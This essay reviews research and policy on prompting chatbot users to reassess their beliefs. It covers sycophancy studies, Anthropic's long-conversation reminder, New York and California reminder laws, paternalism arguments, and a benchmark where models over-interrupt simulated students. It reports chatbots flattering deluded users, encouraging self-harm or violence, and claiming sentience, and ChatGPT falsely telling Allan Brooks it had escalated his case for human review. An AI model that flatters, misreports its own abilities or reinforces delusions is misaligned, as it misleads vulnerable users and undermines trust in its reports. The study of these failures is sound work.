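Another change in the same announcement comes closer to prompting reassessment. When a user asks something like whether to leave a partner, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to ask questions and weigh the pros and cons instead of giving an answer. This resembles the decisional balance that Miller and Rollnick recommend when a counsellor shouldn't favour one choice. But the user has to present the matter as an open question, so someone who has already decided and only wants help wording the breakup message might never trigger it.

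OpenAI also admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, and its later changes concentrated on users in distress. The commentary *AI craziness mitigation efforts* describes an update on mental health concerns to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and quotes OpenAI's report on a model update intended to improve responses to problems such as psychosis and mania. These changes affect how the model replies, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. A pop-up has an advantage here because separate software can display it however far the conversation has drifted.

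### Anthropic's long-conversation reminder

In 2025, Anthropic began adding a reminder to users' messages in long conversations with Claude. The reminder was meant for Claude and did not appear in the chat, although some users found it in the display of Claude's reasoning. Fitzgerald quotes parts of it in *The Long Conversation Problem*. The reminder told Claude not to open a reply by praising the user's idea, and to evaluate theories critically instead of automatically agreeing with them. It also told Claude to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved if it noticed signs of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality.

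This requires nothing of the user, so it isn't strictly a reassessment prompt. But a model that has just been told to look for flaws may well point some out, even though the user didn't ask it to. That could have helped the tenant if it had led the assistant to compare the dates on her bills.

Fitzgerald's essay fiercely attacks the reminder, arguing that people doing ordinary intellectual work saw Claude receive instructions to watch them for mental illness and then turn cold and critical. Fitzgerald quotes one user whose long conversations all ended up being about how annoying the reminders were. The reminder also appeared repeatedly while Fitzgerald was using Claude to discuss it.

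The essay gives no figures, so its claims of widespread psychological harm are hard to assess. Its complaint about being watched has some basis, because the reminder instructed Claude to watch for growing detachment from reality even in conversations that began harmlessly. Its complaint about timing is also reasonable, because a conversation's length is a poor sign of psychosis and most people who have long conversations with Claude are presumably well. If the reminder makes Claude even slightly too quick to see symptoms, most of the users Claude suspects are unwell will be healthy.

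Anthropic has since added rules that address some of these complaints, though not necessarily because of them. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) publishes the instructions Claude receives at the start of a conversation. The April 2026 version says that the long-conversation reminder exists to help Claude remember its instructions, and that Claude should continue normally if the reminder isn't relevant. It also says that reasonable disagreement with Claude does not count as detachment from reality. The September version, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), still lists the reminder but tells Claude not to diagnose users or make claims about their mental state.

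Under another September rule, when Claude is worried about a user's mental health, it should raise its concerns kindly and avoid "recounting or auditing the conversation or its prior behavior". This caution is understandable, because a person in crisis might take such an audit as an attack. However, explaining how the assistant had been agreeing with her could also give her new information about how far to trust it, which is one of the few things that can change a careful reasoner's mind in Chandra and colleagues' model.

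Outsiders can't tell exactly what Claude's users receive in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, used in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Claude also receives unpublished instructions for particular features. An automated comparison on the same site showed that the September prompt no longer included some rules against encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting users to keep talking.

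### How often Claude changed course

Anthropic has published measurements of how its models behave in conversations that have already gone wrong, although none isolates the effect of the reminder. It took real conversations that users had shared, most relevantly ones with older versions of Claude, and had newer models continue them from the middle. This is a hard test because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

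In conversations about suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%. In a broad set of older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. Some of these older conversations may have needed little correction, since the set was not limited to those with bad replies. Even so, Anthropic concluded that all three models had considerable room to improve.

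The same models had scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1 when another AI tested them in simulated conversations. A model that rarely starts flattering people can therefore still continue flattery that is already in the conversation. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that encouraged it to push back, though testers sometimes found its pushback excessive. These models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

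Claude has also given users a reminder that nobody seems to have designed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* that hundreds of Reddit users had described Claude urging them to rest, sometimes several times in one night. One user often received this advice at about 8:30 in the morning. An Anthropic employee called the behavior a "character tic" that the company hoped to fix. Whatever the cause, this suggests that a model shouldn't base reminders on the time of day unless it can check the time.

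### Reminder laws in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025. Both laws require reminders every three hours, but for different groups of people.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must receive periodic reminders | Anyone in the state who uses an AI companion for personal purposes | Users the operator knows are minors |
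| When | At the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | At least every three hours in a continuing interaction |
| Required content | The user is not communicating with a human | The user should take a break, and the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

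New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) gives the wording of New York's reminder, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* gives the penalty. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and it sets no interval for repeating the notice. California Assembly's *SB 243* summarises an earlier draft that would have required reminders every three hours for all users.

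Both laws target chatbots that act as companions. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes customer service bots and systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions, with similar exclusions. How these definitions apply to a general assistant is debatable, because one person may use it for spreadsheets and another for company.

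The interval is also inexact. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that New York's law doesn't define when one interaction ends and another begins. If someone chats for two hours, has dinner and chats for two more, it isn't clear whether a reminder is due.

Neither law requires anyone to ask users about their beliefs. If the tenant's assistant did count as a companion, the notice New York requires would tell her that it wasn't human, which has no bearing on what she believes about her meter. The next notice would come three hours later, probably after she had reached 90% confidence, since that took only about a dozen messages.

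From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many times they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The required reports do not cover the three-hour reminders, so they won't show whether the reminders have any effect.

### Telling users what they already know

Most people who talk to a chatbot know that it is one. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. Afterwards, 98% of participants who saw no label correctly identified it as AI, compared with 99% of those who saw an AI label. For another group, a notice disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its persuasiveness. Fewer people remembered that notice (79%, compared with 98% for the AI label), but it gave them information they could use to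 judge what they read. In Ibrahim and colleagues' warning-label experiment, a banner identifying the chatbot as AI had no significant effect on how right people felt they were in a quarrel.

Lawmakers can reply that the reminder is meant to interrupt users, not to inform them. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who accepts that users know they are talking to an AI but argues that they begin to respond to it emotionally as if it were human, and that the reminder interrupts this process. The governor's announcement, reposted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, likewise lists the reminders under the aim of interrupting extended use. On this view, the right test is whether people become less attached or stop sooner.

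Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study the effects of chatbots on health, doubt that the reminders will pass that test. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, in which they argue that mandatory reminders are unlikely to protect people who deliberately sought out a chatbot to talk to, and may worsen the distress of already isolated people. Being reminded how different a chatbot is from them might also upset people who are confiding in it about a problem, The Independent explains. The researchers want to know when reminders should appear and when they should pause. They also call for research into the best wording and into how reminders affect emotional dependence, according to Michigan State University (2026).

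This was an opinion article, so it gives reasons to expect harm but doesn't measure any. Its argument about distress also applies less to reassessment prompts. Asking the tenant "How many days does each bill cover?" doesn't remind her that she is alone. But asking a lonely user whether her only confidant really understands her could hurt her in the way the researchers describe, and she might need support along with the question.

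### Allan Brooks's month with ChatGPT

In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in a delusional spiral with ChatGPT that began with an apparent mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed over a million words of the transcripts with Brooks's permission for *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). He found that ChatGPT had told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet's security. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the National Security Agency and other government bodies.

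The clearest opportunity for a prompt was probably when ChatGPT suggested contacting the authorities. Without determining whether the mathematics was correct, a system could have detected that the claim was extraordinary and that Brooks was about to act on it outside the chat. It could have asked, "Has a security expert with no connection to this conversation reproduced the weakness?" Brooks could have answered that, and a "no" would have shown him what evidence he needed. ChatGPT did not yet have break reminders, but a suggestion to rest would not have challenged the discovery.

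Adler also reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Reminders could therefore be triggered by what the assistant writes, which may be easier to judge than what the user believes. The usefulness of this trigger would depend on how often the same tools flag harmless conversations, which one person's transcripts can't show.

Brooks's experience is a warning about prompts that rely on the same model that misled the user. Once he realised that ChatGPT had misled him, he told it that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that it was, and said that his distress had automatically triggered one alert and that it had triggered another itself. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

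ChatGPT had invented all of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the model could not send a conversation for human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged one. Brooks doubted a claim and tried to check it, as a good reassessment prompt would encourage, but his only source was the system that had made the claim. A prompt to think again should therefore also direct users to something outside the conversation, such as a document, a qualified person or at least a separate chat that starts from a neutral position.

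People at OpenAI did not provide that outside check either. Brooks wrote to its support team about severe psychological harm and offered the transcripts. After an automated exchange, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing its memory. He complained that this missed the point, and the next reply was a general message about AI errors. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, also brought no sign that anyone had considered the details. Adler recommends that companies staff their support teams to handle such cases and test whether their chatbots describe their own abilities honestly.

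### The chat logs of 19 users

Brooks's case is unusually well documented, but it is a single case. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. They had a language model apply the codes, and its decisions agreed with human judgements 77.9% of the time on a sample of 560 messages.

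By this coding, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of chatbot messages according to one passage in the paper, and in more than 80% according to another. One of the most common forms, found in 36.3% of chatbot messages, was summarizing the user's own statements back to them. Counsellors use such summaries in motivational interviewing, but the chatbots often went on to describe the user's idea as unique or hugely important.

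The logs also show why a "not human" notice may not address the belief that matters, which is that the chatbot is sentient. All 19 users attributed sentience to the chatbot, and one described the exchange as a conversation "between two sentient beings". A user can believe that a machine is conscious and still agree that it isn't human.

Reminders timed by the length of a conversation would have missed many conversations, since half had 14 messages or fewer. But those short conversations contained at most about 9% of all messages, and a reminder after 14 messages would have reached the longer ones. The greater difficulty is that some users spread their messages over hundreds of conversations. One repeatedly pasted in a saved text to restore the chatbot's personality. A message counter that resets with every chat would start from zero each time, even though the user's belief had carried over.

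Triggers based on content can also be wrong, even when the content is alarming. The language model flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and the researchers confirmed 69. It flagged 133 as expressing violent thoughts, and they confirmed 82, so almost four in ten of those flags were false alarms. The model was supposed to flag only clear matches, and these thoughts are probably easier to detect than a mistaken inference about an electricity bill.

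The chatbots often responded badly when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. They discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After violent thoughts, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, although one passage in the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17%. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to chatbots in late 2026.

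### What harmed users' logs can't reveal

Detailed logs are good evidence of how failures happen, because they show what the chatbot wrote and what the user did next. Brooks's transcripts prove that a chatbot can falsely confirm its own claim when a user questions it. One such case is enough for a designer to test for this failure.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but this doesn't establish that such messages prolonged them. People who were already deeply involved may have been more likely both to send these messages and to keep talking. Jared Moore, who led the study, was cautious about cause, telling Futurism that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals (Dupré, 2026, *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*).

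The logs can't show how common spirals are either. The researchers recruited people who believed a chatbot had harmed them, including members of a support group and people journalists had written about, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so all 19 users had delusions. The study's percentages describe messages within these conversations, not the risk to an ordinary user. To find out whether grand praise is a warning sign, researchers would also have to apply the same codes to the chats of people who came to no harm.

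Prevention is even harder to study this way. Suppose a reminder leads someone to check a strange idea with a friend on the second day, and the friend talks her out of it. She has no harm to report, so researchers never see her logs. Someone who dismisses the same reminder and spirals for a month may well volunteer hers. Volunteered logs would therefore contain the reminder's failures and almost none of its successes, which could make a useful reminder look worthless.

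The researchers ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful episodes, including borderline cases where nobody reported harm. Because companies know how many people use their products, this data would help estimate how often these episodes occur. To measure whether reminders prevent them, a company would also have to choose at random which users see reminders. OpenAI is well placed to do this because it already plans to vary when and how its break reminders appear.

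## How users react, and when a prompt is paternalistic

A company could randomise its prompts to learn whether they change what people believe, but it would also need to know whether people tolerate them. Three bad reactions are easy to confuse. An irritated user may dismiss the prompt and carry on. A user who feels talked down to may defend the belief more firmly, out of pride. A user who leaves sees no more prompts, and may move to an assistant that agrees more readily. Most experiments have measured how much people enjoyed a conversation and whether they would come back, which tells us little about whether feeling talked down to makes people defend their beliefs.

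### People prefer the chatbot that agrees

*맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions.

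People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The unmodified chatbot had about the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and engagement, so users are probably used to agreement, and a prompt that questions them will stand out. Lee gives the direction of these results but not their size. The experiment measured whether people felt they had learned something, not whether they made better decisions.

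Hall and Hart took the longer replies as a sign of deeper thought, but people also write at length when they are defending themselves, which can make them harder to persuade. In the experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. People who thought they were talking to a person argued back more, and finding new reasons for their position made them harder to persuade. Those who knew they were talking to an AI mostly listened. Tomaino argues that people find it satisfying to change someone's mind but assume they can't change an AI's. When participants were told that the AI could be persuaded, they argued more, and the AI lost some of the persuasive advantage it had over a supposed person.

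This could be a problem for a reassessment prompt. An assistant that has agreed with the tenant for a dozen messages must look very easy to persuade, so when it finally questions her about the meter, she may argue back as she would with a person. Nobody appears to have tested this. In Tomaino's experiments, the AI also lost its advantage over a human when people received a message they couldn't answer, so removing the reply box might not help.

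In one study from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people had a short conversation about a personal situation with each of three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. They then chose which one they most wanted to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI. The test statistic implies that the other two received 125 and 102 votes, but not which received more, so either 25% or about 20% of participants chose the challenging AI. Those who picked the sycophantic AI tended to cite feeling understood and the ease of the conversation. Objective advice was a more common reason among those who picked the challenging one.

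Users' preferences after three messages don't show whether they would stop using an AI. In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues divided 1,364 US adults among a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, and no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The sycophantic group consistently felt better after talking and found the conversations more helpful. About 16% of people with an AI didn't finish the study, and the dropout rate did not differ significantly among the three AI groups. This is mildly reassuring, but participants were paid, with a $10 bonus for completing every session, and ordinary users have no such incentive to stay with an AI when they could switch to a rival.

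Prompting users to reassess political beliefs may be harder. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, Steve Rathje and colleagues ran experiments in which people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with chatbots. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* describes what appears to be the same research, and reports that people enjoyed disagreeable chatbots less and were less keen to use them again, but their views did not become less extreme.

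### Limits to the taste for flattery

People don't always want more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from 30 kinds, including investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing with a stranger. Before some decisions, they could talk to an ordinary chatbot, and before others, to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less keen to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.10).

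The ordinary chatbot was already fairly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's initial leaning than one that didn't, and for the other version the gap was 59 points. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as validating as people like. Their experiment didn't include a chatbot less agreeable than the ordinary one, so it doesn't show how people would react to being challenged. The decisions were also less personal than a quarrel with a partner, and people may care more about good advice when their feelings aren't at stake.

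Some users ask for pushback. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up, gave it deliberately weak business ideas and complained that it approved of them all. Another, with health anxiety, objected that it gave them statistics about illnesses without asking why they wanted them, which made their spiralling worse. Others had turned to an agreeable chatbot for comfort after trauma or during long isolation. People who post about flattery aren't typical users, but the same prompt could be welcome to one person and hurtful to another.

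The anxious user's complaint also shows why irritation is a poor guide to whether a user wanted a prompt. A question might have annoyed them at the time, but they would still have preferred it to the figures.

### Measuring reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the theory of reactance in 1966, held that people try to restore a threatened freedom, often by wanting the forbidden option more. A person told what to think might likewise hold on to a belief to show that nobody else decides what they believe. Reactance is therefore worse than boredom or irritation, because it can strengthen a false belief.

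A chatbot can be tedious without threatening anyone's freedom, so low enjoyment doesn't establish reactance. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) measured reactance directly in *Polite But Boring?*. They asked 158 people to imagine intending to do something that went against advice they had decided to follow, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. The direct version told them what they should and should not do, and the polite one asked whether they had considered something else. The third expressed disapproval as if by accident, then corrected itself.

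| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Got attention and made me stop and think | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

Politeness clearly reduced anger and the sense of threat. Even the direct message left most people fairly calm, with average ratings well below the midpoint of 4. But the three styles did not differ significantly in how much they made people stop and think, which is the purpose of a reassessment prompt. Some participants found the polite messages boring. A polite prompt may therefore avoid a backlash without making users think any more than a direct one would.

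The participants were acting out intentions that the researchers had given them, and the scenarios concerned behaviour rather than beliefs. The tenant might react more strongly to a challenge to a belief she had spent an hour building. Cox and colleagues also describe earlier research on the wording and timing of prompts. Requests followed by a reminder that the person was free to refuse seemed less threatening than direct or polite requests, and more people complied with them. Attempts to reduce social media use provoked reactance when they didn't suit what the person was doing at the time. Robots that subtly revealed their motives could also provoke it if people thought they were being manipulated. A question might seem similarly manipulative if the assistant plainly knows the answer.

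Conlon and Schwardmann also considered reactance. Their ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average, which could have been because people were rebelling against its flattery, but the researchers found no evidence of this.

Cox and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt talked down to. Their scale for threats to freedom covered pressure and manipulation, but a prompt can be patronising without pressuring or manipulating anyone. For example, "Let's slow down and think about this together!" puts little pressure on the tenant, but she might find it more insulting than being told to check the dates.

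### The argument that prompts are paternalistic

Some people would object to such a prompt even if it annoyed nobody. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The user did not ask anyone to examine her beliefs.
2. By prompting her, the assistant presumes that something is wrong with her thinking.
3. It does so for her own good.
4. It therefore treats a competent adult as someone whose thinking needs supervision, which is disrespectful even when it helps.

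Philosophers disagree about whether the first three steps are enough. Gerald Dworkin's widely used definition also requires a paternalistic act to interfere with the person's liberty or autonomy. A message that the tenant can ignore hardly interferes, but one that stops her from sending her letter until she answers does. Jonathan Quong doesn't require interference. He locates the wrong in trying to benefit someone because of a low opinion of their ability to decide well, so even a gentle question could be paternalistic. Whether it is depends largely on the second step.

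Three kinds of prompt put the argument under different strains.

| Step | Neutral question, such as "How many days does each bill cover?" | Prompt the user switched on | Prompt shown only for some political views |
|---|---|---|---|
| She did not ask | True | False | True |
| It presumes a fault in her thinking | Depends on why it appeared | Only a fault that she has said she might have | True, and only of people on one side |
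| It is for her own good | True | True, by her own account | Doubtful |

Even a neutrally worded question can imply that the user has made a mistake, depending on who else receives it. The question about days implies this about the tenant if it appears only when the system has detected a mistake, but not if everyone who uploads two bills sees it. Triggered prompts do less damage to true beliefs than scheduled ones because they single people out, but people may resent being singled out.

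However, missing a fact is different from reasoning badly. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back without truly infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the danger is not certain, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide. Similarly, the tenant doesn't want to refuse to pay a correct bill. A neutral question is not always the least paternalistic choice, because it can make her guess what the assistant has already worked out. Telling her that the bill covers 61 days respects her more, because it treats her as someone who will know what to do with the information.

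Prompts are easiest to defend when the user has turned them on herself. She may later change her mind, so they have to be easy to turn off. But a user who is becoming convinced she has made a great discovery is likely to turn the prompts off just when they might help. The people who turn them on may also be those who already question themselves. If the company turns the prompts on for everyone, a user who leaves them on hasn't necessarily agreed to them.

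If a company prompts only one party's supporters to reassess their beliefs, in order to win votes for another party, the prompts are manipulative. That is worse than paternalism, because the company isn't acting for the users' good. A company with better motives could still use a biased detector to choose which beliefs to question. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of true beliefs on one side and 5% on the other, and people drop 5% of the true beliefs they are asked about. Out of 1,000 true beliefs on each side, the first side would lose ten and the second two or three.

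To test whether the system is fair, developers could write matched claims that favour opposite sides, with equally strong evidence against each, and check that the system questions them equally often. Comparing the number of prompts each side receives would be a worse test, because one side may hold more false beliefs about a given subject. Passing the matched-claims test would remove the complaint about bias, but users could still object that they never asked for the prompts.

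### Nudges, boosts and epistemic paternalism

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges, which steer people's choices in a predictable direction without removing any options or changing the incentives much. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a standard example. Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges with boosts, which build skills that people can use for their own purposes. A prompt could be either. Making "Save as draft" larger than "Send" would nudge the tenant towards delay, while showing her how to work out a daily cost from any bill would be a boost.

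Boosts are easier to reconcile with respect for users, because they require users' cooperation and leave them less dependent on the assistant. But a prompt counts as a boost only if the skill remains when the prompts stop, and the evidence for that is discouraging. After a month of AI conversations, Rani and colleagues' participants were no better at judging news without the AI. A company that calls its prompts boosts should have to show that users still do better after the prompts stop.

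Alvin Goldman introduced the term "epistemic paternalism" in 1991 for controlling what people learn so that their beliefs will be more accurate. Courts do this when they exclude evidence that jurors might give too much weight. A reassessment prompt is a milder case because it withholds no information from the user and may add some.

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, argues that such interference is justified because people are too overconfident to seek out correction themselves. This is a good argument against leaving every prompt to an optional setting. The tenant was 90% sure, so she had no reason to look for such a setting. But Ahlstrom-Vij also requires evidence that the interference is highly likely to improve some people's beliefs and make nobody's worse. With many users, any prompt with a loss rate above zero will probably fail this test.

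That condition may be too strict, since even an ordinary correction would fail it if it were ever wrong. A more workable version would require the expected gains to clearly exceed the losses, and require more evidence the harder the prompt is to ignore. Either way, a company would need to measure the loss rate before it could claim to act for its users' good.

### The case that the assistant owes a check

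The assistant encouraged the tenant's suspicion from the start, so it isn't an outsider meddling in her private thinking, as the paternalism argument implies. A pharmacist who misreads a label and tells a customer to take two tablets ought to ring her when he notices, and it would be odd to call this paternalistic just because she hadn't asked him to. People who help cause a mistake have a duty to correct it. Software may not be able to have such a duty, but the company behind it can.

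Evidence that assistants change people's standards for forming beliefs supports this argument. In the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, AI advice made people less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice appeared on the screen without their asking for it. If a company's assistant can raise users' confidence without being asked, the company has a weak basis for objecting to prompts that lower it on the grounds that users didn't request them.

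This defence also changes what the prompt should contain. The assistant could tell the tenant, "I agreed that the meter might be faulty without comparing the dates on your bills. One covers 61 days and the other 30." The fault is now the assistant's, so the second step of the paternalism argument no longer applies. She also learns something about how far to trust its earlier replies.

The duty covers only beliefs the assistant helped to form, so it doesn't justify questioning a user's religion because she once mentioned it. It is also mainly a duty to correct, so when the assistant knows the answer, asking her to reflect may not be enough. We also can't assume that every user has been harmed. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot favoured the user's side but still improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with right answers, apparently because it also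 supplied useful information. A company owes users a check for particular mistakes, and a chatbot's general tendency to agree doesn't show that one has occurred.

There is also a commercial obstacle. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made participants more eager to return, so a company that decided when to prompt a reassessment based on users' enjoyment would seldom prompt one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

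Both companies publish and revise documents on how their models should behave, so the wording in December 2026 may differ from the versions compared here.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec (February 2025) | Anthropic's constitution for Claude (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Point out a possible conflict with the user's wider goals, generally once, then accept the user's decision | Respect people's decisions about their own lives, and protect their ability to reason for themselves |
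| Honesty | Don't flatter, and don't steer people by hiding facts or emphasising them selectively | A strong duty not to deceive, and a weaker one to volunteer information the user would want |
| Preaching | Avoid being condescending | Avoid moralising when nobody has asked for ethical guidance, and avoid condescension about people's ability to decide |

OpenAI's first Model Spec, in May 2024, was more hands-off and included a rule against trying to change anyone's mind. If a user believed that the Earth is flat, for example, the assistant was to state the facts and then leave the matter alone. In the 2025 version, OpenAI dropped that rule and told models to seek the truth together with the user, which leaves more room for a follow-up question.

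Under either document, the assistant should tell the tenant about the dates. She wants to pay only what she owes, and her letter conflicts with that goal, so she would obviously want the information. Anthropic's test of what the user would want substitutes for consent, which answers the first step of the paternalism argument in cases like hers. The test is less helpful with someone attached to a conspiracy theory, who may not want the evidence now but might be glad of it later. The company has to decide which of these wishes counts.

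Neither document offers much support for prompts on a fixed schedule. OpenAI's limit of roughly one warning per concern would rule out asking the tenant about her meter every few minutes, and a general invitation to reconsider contains no information she might want. The limit would also reduce habituation, but if she misses the one message about the dates because she is busy finishing her letter, the assistant has already given its warning.

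## How well models choose the moment, and how they can be trained

An assistant that raises each concern only about once has to choose its moment well. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this, but mostly with offers of help on a task, which are easier to study than responses to a false belief.

### Interrupting a simulated student

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) introduces INT-BENCH, a test in which one language model acts as a teacher and another as a student. The student, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, first works through a problem step by step, and the researchers record whether its answer is right. They then show this reasoning to the teacher 50 characters (eight or nine words) at a time and ask after each piece whether to interrupt. The teacher can send one message, after which the student continues from that point and answers again.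 The teacher has the correct solution throughout but doesn't know how the student's attempt will end.

Four teacher models each watched student attempts at 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers, three times over. They interrupted in 90% of episodes, typically 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. In a second version, the teachers saw the whole attempt and whether the answer was right before choosing whether and where to interrupt. They interrupted in 54% of these episodes, typically just past the halfway point, and in under 3% of the cases where the student was right.

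The models could therefore leave a successful student alone once the student was known to have succeeded. When the outcome was unknown, they could have waited to see more with no disadvantage, yet GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually interrupted after one or two pieces. The other two models waited longer. The table shows how often each model interrupted a student who was on course for the right answer.

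| Teacher model | Mathematics | Brain teasers | Code debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 68% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 26% | 74% |

In mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash was good at detecting attempts that were going wrong. Judging by its overall interruption rate, it stopped about 94% of them, seven times the rate for attempts that were going right. In code debugging, the ratio was only about 1.2. For all models and subjects together, it was about 1.25, well below the 1.8 that the illustrative detector needed when one belief in ten was false.

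The interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one 25.5% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 5.4% of the time. Both figures are shares of all interruptions. A rough conversion from the published figures gives a correction rate of 41% of wrong answers and a loss rate of 14% of right answers. At those rates, by the threshold rule, interrupting everyone helps only if more than about a quarter of the answers would be wrong. This student was wrong 57% of the time, so even indiscriminate interruption raised its accuracy. A user who is right nine times in ten and responds the same way would lose about three right answers for each one she gained.

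Some of these changes may have been due to chance. The student model's output varies from run to run, so a few answers would probably have changed in each direction if it had redone the rest of its reasoning without a message. Teo and colleagues did not include that condition.

Telling GPT-5.2 to interrupt only if truly necessary made little difference. It still interrupted every attempt at code debugging, and just as early. When it was given the outcome, its interruption rate fell only from 53% to 49%. The researchers tried this wording on one model and one subject, so it may work better with a model less prone to interrupting.

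Even a detector with a low error rate per message could produce an unnecessary prompt in most long conversations, because it checks so many times. Suppose an assistant checks for a false belief after every message and wrongly finds one 2% of the time. If its errors are independent, a conversation of 50 messages has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

### How human teachers compared

Teo and colleagues also recruited 50 people to teach the same simulated student, using 30 of the brain teasers. Only half of them knew how each attempt would end.

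| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted, outcome unknown | 74% | 94% |
| Typical point of interruption, outcome unknown | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Interrupted a student who would be right, outcome unknown | 37% | 72% |
| Interrupted a student who would be right, outcome known | 40% | 0% |

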